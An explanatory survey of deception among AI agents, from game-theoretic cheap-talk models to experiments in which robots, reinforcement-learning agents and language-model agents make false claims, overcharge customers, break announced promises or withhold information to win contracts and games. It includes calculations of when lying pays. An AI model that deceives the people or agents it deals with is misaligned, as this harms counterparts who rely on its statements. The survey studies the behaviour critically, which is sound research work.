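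When the robots compete, however, one can benefit by lying. Suppose each robot counts only its own observations, has time for one point, and gets nothing at a point where the other arrived first. Both know about P1 and P2. R2 will take P2 for a net 3, which leaves R1 with P1 and a net 1. R1 now reports a nonexistent third point, supposedly worth 6, which R2 could reach at a cost of 1. If R2 believes the report, it sets off expecting a net 5, and R1 takes P2 for a net 2. R1 gains 1 by lying, and R2 ends up at −1 instead of 3. One of the lies in the 1993 paper is also a claim about a phantom goal that benefits the agent making it.

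The 1993 paper also describes a lie that does not benefit the liar, which the competing robots can illustrate. R1 might tell R2 that P2 is blocked. R1 would gain from this warning only if it were false and kept R2 away from P2. R2 therefore does best to ignore it, and the lie gains R1 nothing.

The same test does not expose the phantom point. If the third point were real but too far for R1, R1 would still want R2 to go there and would gain the same 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee acknowledged this limit in 1993: sometimes the sender's interest is consistent with both truth and falsehood, and the receiver cannot tell which one it has received. R2 then needs other evidence, such as how often R1's tips have been right. With these numbers, the trip is worth making only if the point has more than a two-thirds chance of existing.

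Sometimes no message has any value. The 1993 paper shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners choose between high and low effort. They get 7 each if both choose high and 6 each if both choose low. If only one chooses high, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each would like the other to believe "I will put in high effort", whether or not it is true. But a partner who believes it still gets 8 from low effort and only 7 from high effort, so the promise changes nothing. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they valued mutual cooperation for its own sake. An AI agent has that motive only if its design or training produced it.

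Talk about plans is more promising in the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter who says "I plan to hunt stag" and expects to be believed does best by following through, getting 9 instead of 8. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would say the same thing, because they get 8 instead of 7 if the other believes it. Robert Aumann argued that this makes the announcement worthless. Farrell and Rabin take the argument seriously but suspect that talking would help a good deal in practice.

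An agent can also gain by lying when it bargains with another agent. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) studied a toy problem in which agents negotiate over how to rearrange a shared set of blocks. Many earlier studies had assumed that negotiating agents knew everything relevant about one another or told the truth. Zlotkin and Rosenschein dropped these assumptions and found that lying benefits an agent in some negotiations. They analysed how the opportunities for such lies vary across three kinds of encounter: cooperative ones, where both agents do better together than alone; compromises, where each would rather have the blocks to itself but a deal is still possible; and outright conflicts. The example of delivery agents that hide or invent letters comes from the same line of research.

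### Why a small conflict makes agents vague

In most of these examples, the sender either tells the truth or says something quite different. But many facts are matters of degree, and a sender whose interests are close to the receiver's may only want to overstate or understate them slightly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information such a sender can convey. The theorem still stands, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects part of the proof.

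Suppose a sales agent knows next month's demand for pumps, *t*, as a fraction of what the warehouse can hold. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The purchasing agent doesn't know *t*, but it hears the sales agent's message and then fills the warehouse to a level *y*. It wants stock to match demand, so its loss is (*y* − *t*)². The sales agent's score depends partly on avoiding shortages, so it wants stock to exceed demand by a small amount *b*, and its loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both agents know that this bias, *b*, is 1/20.

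Exact reporting would not last. If the purchasing agent took every figure at face value, the sales agent would add 0.05. If the purchasing agent subtracted 0.05 to compensate, the sales agent would add 0.10, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this escalation depends on every message having a precise meaning. If the purchasing agent distinguishes only a few messages, choosing the next one up may overstate the figure by more than the sales agent wants.

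Suppose there are three messages, "low", "medium" and "high", each covering a range of demand. The purchasing agent fills the warehouse to the middle of the range it hears. At the cut-point between two ranges, the sales agent must find both messages equally good, or it would switch to the better one on one side of the cut. This means that its preferred level at the cut-point, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two stock levels. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 here. If the lowest range has length *d*, then

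*d* + (*d* + 0.2) + (*d* + 0.4) = 1, so *d* = 2/15

The cut-points are 2/15 and 7/15, or about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth message would require four lengths that add up to 4*d* + 1.2, which is more than 1, so three is the maximum. In general, *k* messages are possible only if *b* is less than 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)). Once *b* reaches 1/4, not even two messages are possible and the purchasing agent learns nothing.

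Arrangements with fewer messages are also stable, including one in which the purchasing agent ignores everything it hears. The table shows both agents' average losses in each case, and what they would lose if the purchasing agent could rely on the sales agent to give exact figures.

| Messages | Cut-points | Stock levels | Purchasing agent's average loss | Sales agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
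| One (no information) | None | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Three | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Exact figures (not stable) | – | Equal to demand | 0 | 0.003 |

With these three messages, the sales agent has no reason to lie. If demand is 0.40, it wants a stock level of 0.45. No message produces that level, but the true one, "medium", comes closest. It produces 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while "high" produces 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The top range has to be the widest because the sales agent always has an incentive to exaggerate demand, and a vague "high" leads to much more stock than it wants when demand is near the cut-point. When a student at the MIT lecture suggested that the sender would be lying part of the time, the lecturer replied that the sender was truthfully saying which range the fact was in.

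The model determines how much information gets through but not the wording. Sobel shows that senders can produce any of its outcomes with honest but incomplete reports, and any informative outcome with false ones. For example, the sales agent could say "0.90" whenever demand is above 7/15. A purchasing agent that knew this would still fill the warehouse to 0.73. Sobel calls such a statement a lie but not a deception, like the inflated praise in a reference letter that every reader discounts.

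The last row of the table shows that the ability to lie hurts the liar too. The sales agent would lose far less on average if it could not shade its figures, and Sobel notes that the same holds across a standard class of these models. But once the agent has seen the demand figure, it always has an incentive to shade it, so a promise to be exact is not credible on its own.

These results depend on demand varying smoothly. In *Lecture 4*, a set of graduate slides on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) shows that exact honesty can still be possible when the facts can take only certain separate values. If demand could only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, a truthful report would leave the sales agent 0.05 from its preferred level, while claiming the next value up would leave it 0.20 away. The agent would stay honest as long as its bias was no more than 1/8. Giving it a form with four boxes would not help if demand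 itself varied smoothly.

A receiver can also learn more by asking the sender to compare options than by asking about one option alone. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, of which the buyer can take at most one. The seller earns the same from selling either, and only the seller knows what each is worth to the buyer. The buyer can trust the seller to say which good is better, because the seller has no stake in that comparison, but can't trust a claim that either good is excellent. In the example, this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off. A buying agent may therefore do better to ask a supplier's agent which of two pumps is more reliable than to ask whether either is reliable.

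Plain lies do persist in some cheap-talk games. Another of Wolitzky's examples, from Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid, fits a diagnostic agent that sells repairs. A machine is equally likely to have a minor or a major fault, and only the agent knows which. The agent earns 1 from a minor repair, 2 from a major one and nothing if the customer declines. The customer gains 1/3 from the right repair and loses 1 from the wrong one, so buying a repair makes sense only if the customer is at least 75 per cent sure it is the right one.

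In equilibrium the agent reports every major fault truthfully and calls a third of the minor faults major. A report of a major fault is then right exactly three times in four, and the customer accepts half of these reports. The agent earns 1 from admitting a minor fault and an average of 1 from exaggerating it, so it has no reason to lie more often or less. Its lies work because they are just rare enough that the customer still accepts some reports of major faults. Unlike the sales agent, it wants the bigger sale whatever the facts are, but it too would earn more, 1.5 on average, if it could be honest and be believed. Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, because they need a sender that doesn't care which message it sends to lie at exactly the right rate.

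### When the agents will deal again

All these examples involve a single encounter, and Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee say that their formula counts only a message's immediate effects. If the agents will meet again, a lie can cost its sender future business. Suppose a lie gains the supplier's agent 10 now, but the buyer finds out and gives it worse terms, which cost it 2 in every later round. The agent weights future rounds by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a point in the next round counts as δ, a point in the round after that as δ², and so on. The total future loss is

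2 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2δ/(1 − δ)

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the loss is 18, which is more than the agent gains by lying. With δ = 0.8 the loss is only 8, so the agent does better by lying. The break-even point is 5/6, or about 0.83. Even a perfectly patient agent should use 0.8 if there is a 20 per cent chance after each round that the two agents will never deal again.

Interacting repeatedly can give an agent a reason to keep its promises without making those promises believable at the start. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output to raise prices. If each will retaliate against cheating, and neither discounts the future too heavily, keeping the agreement is in both firms' interest. But a firm that planned to cheat would make the same proposal, because it would profit for one round while its rival cut output.

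*Relational Communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2019) models an informed sender and a decision-making receiver who deal with each other repeatedly and can make voluntary payments. Full disclosure by the sender can always be an equilibrium in this model, however their interests differ, but it is not always the best arrangement. When the receiver's decisions respond strongly to information, extreme news tempts the receiver to break the agreement, and both do better if the sender's reports group the extreme cases together.

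The calculation for the supplier's agent assumes that the buyer always discovers the lie. If the buyer discovers it only half the time, the expected loss at δ = 0.9 falls from 18 to 9, which is less than the 10 gained from the lie, so the agent gains by lying. It also gains if it can return under a new name or knows that this is its last sale. Even when discovery is certain, a loss of 18 deters a lie worth 10 but not one worth 20, so the agent might answer truthfully about hundreds of small orders and lie about a large one.

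## Do agents that learn from experience discover lying?

The robot that invented a phantom observation point used a model of its rival to work out what the rival would do. A learning agent can arrive at the same lie without such a model. It tries different messages and keeps only the ones that raise its score. If receivers act on a false message and the agent scores more as a result, the agent learns to keep sending it. Researchers have looked for this effect since the 2000s, first in simulated robots and more recently in language-model agents.

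### Early experiments: robots competing for food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues placed colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also, without penalty, switch on a blue light that the others could see. Robots gained points for time at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Only eight of the ten could feed at once, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its own place.

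Each robot's behaviour depended on 30 numbers, which set how strongly its sensors affected its movement and its light. The numbers started out random. In each of 500 generations, the researchers picked 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, then recombined and mutated their numbers to make the next generation. No robot learned during its own life, so the learning took place across generations.

The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were identical or unrelated, and whether they bred the next generation from the best individual robots or from all the robots in the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times. When the robots were identical, or the researchers selected whole colonies, useful signals evolved and colonies did better with lights than without. In some runs the robots lit up near the food and approached one another's lights, and in others they lit up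 near the poison and mostly avoided one another's lights.

Misleading signals evolved only when the robots were unrelated and the researchers selected the best individuals, so that a robot gained nothing from its neighbours' success. In all 20 runs, these robots tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of those runs, other robots still tended to approach the light. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

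Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots followed misleading lights because the lights had once been informative. Early robots flashed at random, but those that found food stayed there, so most of the blue light came from near the food and approaching it helped other robots find food. Once robots had evolved to approach blue light, a robot could draw competitors away from the food by lighting up somewhere else. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if false signals had made it less useful.

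Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this process in more detail. When they forced competing robots to flash at random, the robots evolved to approach blue light and kept doing so. When flashing could evolve, the light became a better guide to the food until generation 16, then a much worse one, because robots began keeping their lights off near the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up there.

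The robots were concealing the food's location rather than signalling falsely, and the concealment was never complete. As the light became a poorer guide to the food, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that shone near the food lost less by doing so. Selection against shining there weakened, and 11 per cent of robots still shone near the food more than half the time.

### One self-interested learner in a cooperative team

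In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams of 6 or 16 agents to maximise the team's total reward on a grid. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to make rewarded actions more likely. The agents' messages were lists of numbers that acquired a meaning during training. The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that learned to maximise only its own reward while the other agents' learning was paused. Finally, they let the team resume learning.

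| Task | Newcomer's reward without messages | With messages | After the team relearned | Average teammate's reward with no newcomer, when misled, and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every free cell | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 67.1, 45.6, 60.8 |
| Visit every free cell in one half | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 52.9, 34.8, 50.8 |
| Reach an assigned destination | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 29.1, 8.9, 27.1 |

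The newcomer earned 112 to 229 per cent more reward when it could send messages. To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a second program to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had seen. When given the newcomer's messages, the same program produced false maps of the area the newcomer had covered. The reward included no term for deception. In a layout where the agents did not compete for the same cells, being able to send messages made no difference to performance.

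The newcomer had two advantages that a real agent might lack. First, its teammates could not adapt at first, and once they could, it did worse than it had without sending messages at all. Second, the training method used the teammates' neural networks to calculate how a small change in the newcomer's messages would alter their actions. An agent from one company would not normally have access to the internals of another company's agent. The experiment shows that self-interest alone can produce false messages, but it probably made them easier to learn to send than they would be in practice. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not train both sides together, which they left to future work.

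### Language-model agents that revise their own strategy

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when language-model agents revise their strategies after competing for work. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two bidders want the same contract. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly promise both, since one would charge $3,500 but take 21 days, and the other would take 10 days but charge $6,500.

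Each bidder knows its own true costs, skills and timetable. A client agent sees only what the bidders say and picks a winner. An auditing agent also sees the private facts and counts false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, and six other models from 2025 played the bidders.

The bidders were instructed to persuade the client to choose them. In one setting the instructions did not mention deception, and in the other they allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves if it would help them win. Even in the first setting, before any of the models had revised anything, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-turn sessions, so they did not need to discover lying through experience.

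A bidder then learned whether it had won, received the client's feedback, wrote an analysis of the result and rewrote its own instructions. The underlying model did not change. The table gives the results before and after this revision for bidders whose instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 0.08 → 0.44 | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
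| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.04 → 0.20 | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |

On average, the agents' win rate rose more than sixfold, while the number of false claims rose by only about a tenth. When deception was allowed, Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56, while its false claims fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82 per session. Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by refining their false claims. Qwen's lies may have become more persuasive, but it may also have learned from the feedback what the client cared about.

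The client is instructed to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 1. They do in the multi-turn debates, but in the single-turn sessions used for the "before" figures, the two bidders' average win rates add up to 0.10 or less. Perhaps the client usually rejected both, although its instructions don't include that option. Of the twelve win rates after revision, only Qwen's 0.56 is higher than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

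### Advice to be honest, advice to deceive

Ying and colleagues also compared three ways of guiding the revision, using ten scenarios and three models. The agents always had permission to deceive. On the neutral path, they reflected without any advice. On the honesty-guided path, they received advice not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. On the deception-guided path, they received advice to win at all costs and put ethics second.

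Agents on the neutral path often chose deception openly in their written reflections, Gemini in 80 per cent of cases and Qwen in 60 per cent. They made about 3.7 false claims per session. On the deception-guided path, Kimi won 90 per cent of its contracts and made 5.5 false claims per session.

On the honesty-guided path, Gemini won every contract, and false claims appeared in a smaller share of turns, about 40 per cent. Yet Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, well above the neutral figure. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra "rhetorical intensity" needed to compete honestly, but they define the measure as the number of distinct deceptive claims, so the agents told not to lie told more lies than the agents given no advice. This path therefore shows how the models responded to advice about honesty, but not how well an honest bidder would do.

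This also weakens the claim that deception transfers better to new situations. Ying and colleagues tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won in all nine, while honesty-guided Qwen won in six (67 per cent). The difference is only three scenarios, and the honesty-guided strategy may not have been honest.

### Which of these results hold up

The most obvious objection is that lying carried no risk, because the client could not check anything and the winner never had to deliver the online shop. The results therefore apply to one-off sales without verification, and are weak evidence of how a supplier would behave if it had to fill the order and wanted repeat business.

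The bidders' only goal was to win, often in scenarios where an honest bid fell short, so the 84 to 94 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often these models lie in general. This setup is less of a problem for the question of whether rewarding only success leads to deception, since a company could easily give its sales agent much the same instructions.

Using a language model as judge matters less, because two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96 per cent of the time. They also largely agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive, with a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

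The false claims were probably not honest errors, because the bidders had the true figures. When asked to assess their own statements, agents on the neutral and honesty-guided paths recognised every deception that the auditor had found. On the deception-guided path, Gemini recognised only 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception, but the agents may have stopped classing an approved tactic as deceptive. Recognising a false claim afterwards doesn't prove that the agent intended it, and the researchers did not test for intent by rerunning the bids with different private figures or a guaranteed contract.

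The experiment does show that all six models readily made false claims when winning was their only goal. The evidence that revision made them more deceptive is weaker. When the instructions did not mention deception, every model lied more after revision, but in only two to four more scenarios out of 50. The experiment also does not establish that lying caused the extra wins.

### Training the model itself

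Rewriting an agent's instructions once is a weak test of learning. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to get the best deal for itself in bargaining where one side knew more than the other. The model became better at bargaining but less honest, whichever side it was trained to play. The reward included no term for deception, and a penalty discouraged the model from straying far from its original behaviour. This is more direct evidence that training on success can produce dishonesty, because the rewards changed the model itself rather than its instructions.

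The effect can also be very small. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, using the pitches that simulated customers preferred in paired comparisons. Under one training method, misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of Qwen's pitches, a 57 per cent relative increase but only about five more pitches in every thousand. Qwen's win rate against its untrained version rose by only 0.08 percentage points. Llama's win rate rose by about 6 points under each of two methods, while its misrepresentation rose from 2.28 per cent to 2.41 per cent under one and 2.60 per cent under the other.

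These rates are far below those in the bidding experiment. One likely reason is that El and Zou gave their models real products they could describe honestly and still sell, whereas many of the bidders could not meet the client's terms.

### Would liars take over a population?

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few agents using a different one do no better and eventually die out. Testing this requires adding some honest agents to a population of liars and comparing their scores. In *Evolving Deception*, one bidder revised its strategy once against an opponent that never revised its own, so the experiment could not show stability.

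Two other studies come closer. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language-model agents write programs to play on their behalf. Over ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to cooperate, some to deceive and some only to maximise their payoff. Agents rarely wrote programs designed mainly to mislead unless they were told to deceive. Seeking payoff alone did not lead them to this kind of deception, perhaps because their opponents could read the code.

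Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how a mixed population would change if types that scored above average became more common. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game, the payoff-maximisers replaced both other types.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, found that whether deception survives depends on whether agents can punish a particular liar. Their agents also had instructions to be deceptive, benevolent or neutral, so the study doesn't test whether agents discover deception. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, deceivers averaged 1.45 points a round against each other, while a benevolent agent averaged 1.68 against a deceiver, so benevolent agents could invade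 a population of deceivers. Deceivers could not invade a benevolent population, where they averaged 1.63 points and the residents averaged 1.90.

By contrast, messages helped a lone deceiver in a game where four agents shared an orchard. Each could harvest apples for itself or clean up waste for everyone's benefit. When the agents could exchange messages, a deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 points a round, while the others earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 and the others 2.14 each. A lone benevolent agent among three deceivers earned 0.79, while the deceivers earned 3.32 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can stop cooperating with a partner that has lied to it, but the other agents in the orchard could not exclude the deceiver from the harvest, and if they stopped cleaning they would lose their own apples too.

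## Do language-model agents lie when they trade or play against each other?

Many of the bidders that lied to win contracts had no honest way of winning. Five studies from 2026 cover a wider range of situations. All of them used agents with opposed interests, but the researchers pushed the agents to deceive to different degrees. One team used a game whose rules give some players the role of deceiver. Others gave agents a goal that deception would help them reach, and in some conditions the researchers neither asked the agents to lie nor told them they could.

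### Lies that the game assigns

In the party game Among Us, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who secretly kill them. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors win once there are as many of them as surviving crewmates, so they have to mislead the others whenever the group meets to discuss a death. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version with four to eight players, all copies of Meta's Llama 3.2. Each agent knew its own role and could see only the players in the same room. At a meeting, the survivors spoke in three rounds and then voted on whom to eject.

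Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive remarks by type. It labelled 91.2 per cent of them equivocation, meaning they were vague or non-committal, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Only 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods, such as a false alibi after a killing, and 0.7 per cent concealed a relevant fact. Gemini could not classify the rest. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but does little to discourage vagueness.

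The labels are weak evidence for that conclusion. Equivocation was also the most common label for the crewmates, who had no killings to hide. About 98 per cent of what the agents said was a proposal or instruction, like "Let's all check Electrical next", and some of what Gemini labelled equivocation may just have been vague. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 remarks agreed on only 73 per cent of them.

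### Lies that the goal invites

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A good product cost the seller $4 to make and a poor one $2. The platform fixed the price at $8 for anything advertised as good and $3 for anything advertised as poor. A seller could therefore make $4 by selling a good product honestly, or $6 by advertising a poor one as good.

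| Product made | Advertised as | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | $4 | $4 |
| Poor | Poor | $1 | $1 |
| Poor | Good | $6 | −$4 |

The researchers told each seller that its only goal was to maximise its total profit, and that it could advertise any quality, whatever it had actually made. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. A sale counted as deceptive if the seller had advertised a poor product as good.

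On average, 46 of the 357 sales in each run (13 per cent) were deceptive, though the number varied widely across the five runs. When sellers could also stake $8 on a claim, which they lost if a buyer proved it false, the average fell to 14 of 462 sales (3 per cent).

13 per cent is low given the incentives. The buyers bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's ratings, so sellers lost no business by lying. Each seller had $18 to spend per round, enough to make nine poor products. It could have earned $54 by advertising all nine as good, compared with $16 by selling four good products honestly. The sellers averaged about $12. They may have held back from lying because they did not know that ratings made no difference. Their instructions mentioned that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

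Lei and colleagues also report that every seller planned to cheat at the end of the game. They base this on an interview in which they asked each seller to imagine that the market was about to close and to choose between switching to low quality "to maximize profit" and remaining honest. In the market itself, the sellers together made about 48 low-quality products in the first round and 10 to 13 in each later round, so there was no rush of low-quality products at the end.

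Financial pressure did not have the expected effect either. When the researchers posted news of rising fees, a price war or an overdue loan in a channel that the sellers shared, deceptive sales averaged only 7 to 10 per run. But the sellers in the original experiment had no such channel, so talking to one another may explain the result.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, gave some of their sellers no goal. They studied services such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Four sellers competed for four customers, and GPT-5.1 played all eight. Each customer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and did not know which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. The sellers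 posted a price for each repair, learned each customer's problem, and then chose which repair to do and which to charge for.

A seller could cheat by doing the cheap repair on a big problem, which left the customer with both the problem and a bill. It could also do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. A customer whose small problem was gone could not tell which repair had fixed it. The sellers wrote no sales pitches, so the false message was the bill.

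The researchers called the agents "Player A" and "Player B" and avoided morally loaded words. Some sellers also received a one-sentence objective. The table shows how often sellers cheated when the same agents dealt with each other for 16 rounds and customers could not tell the sellers apart. The last row comes from an experiment with people under nearly the same rules, published in 2011 by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter.

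| Seller's objective | Cheap repair for a big problem | Charge for an expensive repair after a cheap one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 61.5% |
| Maximise its own payoff | 100% | 99.4% |
| Fairness between itself and the customer | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Human sellers | 73% | 79% |

Sellers without a goal left big problems unfixed as reliably as self-interested sellers did. The 61.5 per cent figure is odd, because Erlei and Meub elsewhere describe overcharging by these sellers as almost universal. In one-off encounters, which the researchers simulated 50 times for each objective, sellers without a goal cheated in both ways whenever they could. Giving sellers a one-sentence objective about fairness or the joint payoff nearly eliminated this cheating. However, sellers with the fairness objective sometimes did expensive repairs on small problems, which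 Erlei and Meub interpret as an attempt to even out the payoffs.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested whether agents do what they announce. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini each managed industry and weapons, and drew on a shared natural resource. An agent could win by surviving for 40 turns or by eliminating everyone else, but all of them lost if the resource ran out. Agents could see what their neighbours owned, and announced whether they would attack in the next turn and whom. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent's next action did not match it. By this measure, 44 per cent of announcements were lies when the researchers had not mentioned lying, and 65 per cent when they had explicitly permitted it.

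The 44 per cent probably includes many changes of plan. If an agent announces an attack and then calls it off because its target has built up enough weapons to defeat it, that counts as a lie, even if the announcement was sincere. The rise to 65 per cent is better evidence of deliberate lying, because permission to lie gives an agent no obvious reason to change its plans more often. Most of the rise came from agents that named one target and struck another, which they did in 17 per cent of announcements without permission and 34 per cent with it. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4 to 2 per cent of cases, which may reflect restraint or may mean that they seldom promised peace.

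To tell a lie from a change of plan, an experimenter needs to know what the agent intended when it made its announcement. In *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Shi (2026) had agents play ten-round games in which each agent privately wrote down what it meant to do and what it would announce, then made its announcement, and then acted. The same model could break anywhere from none to 99 per cent of its promises, depending on the game. Where agents often broke their promises, their announcements had usually contradicted their private plans, in many conditions more than 90 per cent of the time. Of all these results, this comes closest to lying in the ordinary sense, though asking agents to write down the intended action and the announcement separately may have encouraged it.

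Shi also tested nine models in one-off games, where the agents did not choose their own promises. In a fishing game, for example, the researcher told an agent how many fish it and the others had announced they would catch, and the agent then privately chose a number from 0 to 5. Across six games, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, though "lying" is a strong word for breaking a promise they had not chosen to make. Another model, GPT-5.1, examined the reasoning behind 20,428 of these broken promises. For most of the models, the reasoning usually either ignored the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the departure.

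Shi also ran a simulation in which agents gathered resources and could send any message they liked, or none. Agents with competing goals planned about a quarter of their deception, and nearly all of the planned deception was silence. An agent would write privately that it meant to withhold something, and then send no message. A researcher who only checked the messages for falsehoods would miss this kind of deception.

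### Did deception help the deceiver?

In the repair markets, cheating was profitable when the agents dealt with each other repeatedly. Over 16 rounds, sellers without a goal earned an average of 2.04 per round, and sellers maximising their own payoff earned 1.31. Sellers with a fairness objective broke even, and those maximising the joint payoff lost 0.82 because they charged too little to cover their costs. But all the sellers in a market had the same objective, so these figures compare markets of cheats with markets of honest sellers and do not show how a cheat would fare against an honest competitor.

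In one-off encounters, the cheats earned nothing because no customers came to them. Customers reacted mainly to price, and only the sellers maximising the joint payoff charged little enough to attract them. Customers stayed away from the fair sellers too, so they were not avoiding dishonesty in particular.

In the online market, sellers earned $2 more from a deceptive sale than from an honest sale of a good product, and they lost no customers by deceiving.

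Impostors in Among Us gained no measurable advantage from how they deceived. Equivocation made up 93.4 per cent of deceptive remarks in winning games and 90.5 per cent in losing ones, and the overall mix of deceptive remarks did not differ significantly between the two. The number of deceptive remarks of each type did not predict the result. Impostors usually won, but Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to the structure of the game, in which hiding is easier than getting a majority to vote for the right player. Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so agents would be likely to make more remarks of every kind.

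In the game with announced attacks, permission to lie raised the average survival rate from 26 to 40 per cent when agents had no record of how truthful the others had been. When they had such a record, permission to lie raised the rate from 32 to 47 per cent. These results are for whole groups, so they do not show that the agents that lied most were the ones that survived.

### Do stronger models lie more?

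The percentages from different experiments cannot be compared directly, because advertising a poor product as good, inflating a bill and abandoning a plan are different acts. GPT-4o deceived buyers in 13 per cent of its sales and GPT-5.1 cheated almost every customer it could, but under different rules. Only Shi tested several models in the same games.

Shi also worked out who would benefit from each broken promise if everyone else did what they had announced. The table shows how often each model broke its promises overall, and how often it broke them in each of three ways when possible.

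| Model | Promises broken | To its own benefit, at no cost to the group | To its own benefit, at the group's expense | To the benefit of nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 91% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 96% | 54% | 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.5% | 82% | 44% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 95% | 54% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 68% | 34% | 38% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54.0% | 68% | 20% | 22% |
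| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 67% | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.6% | 53% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 36% | 10% | 25% |

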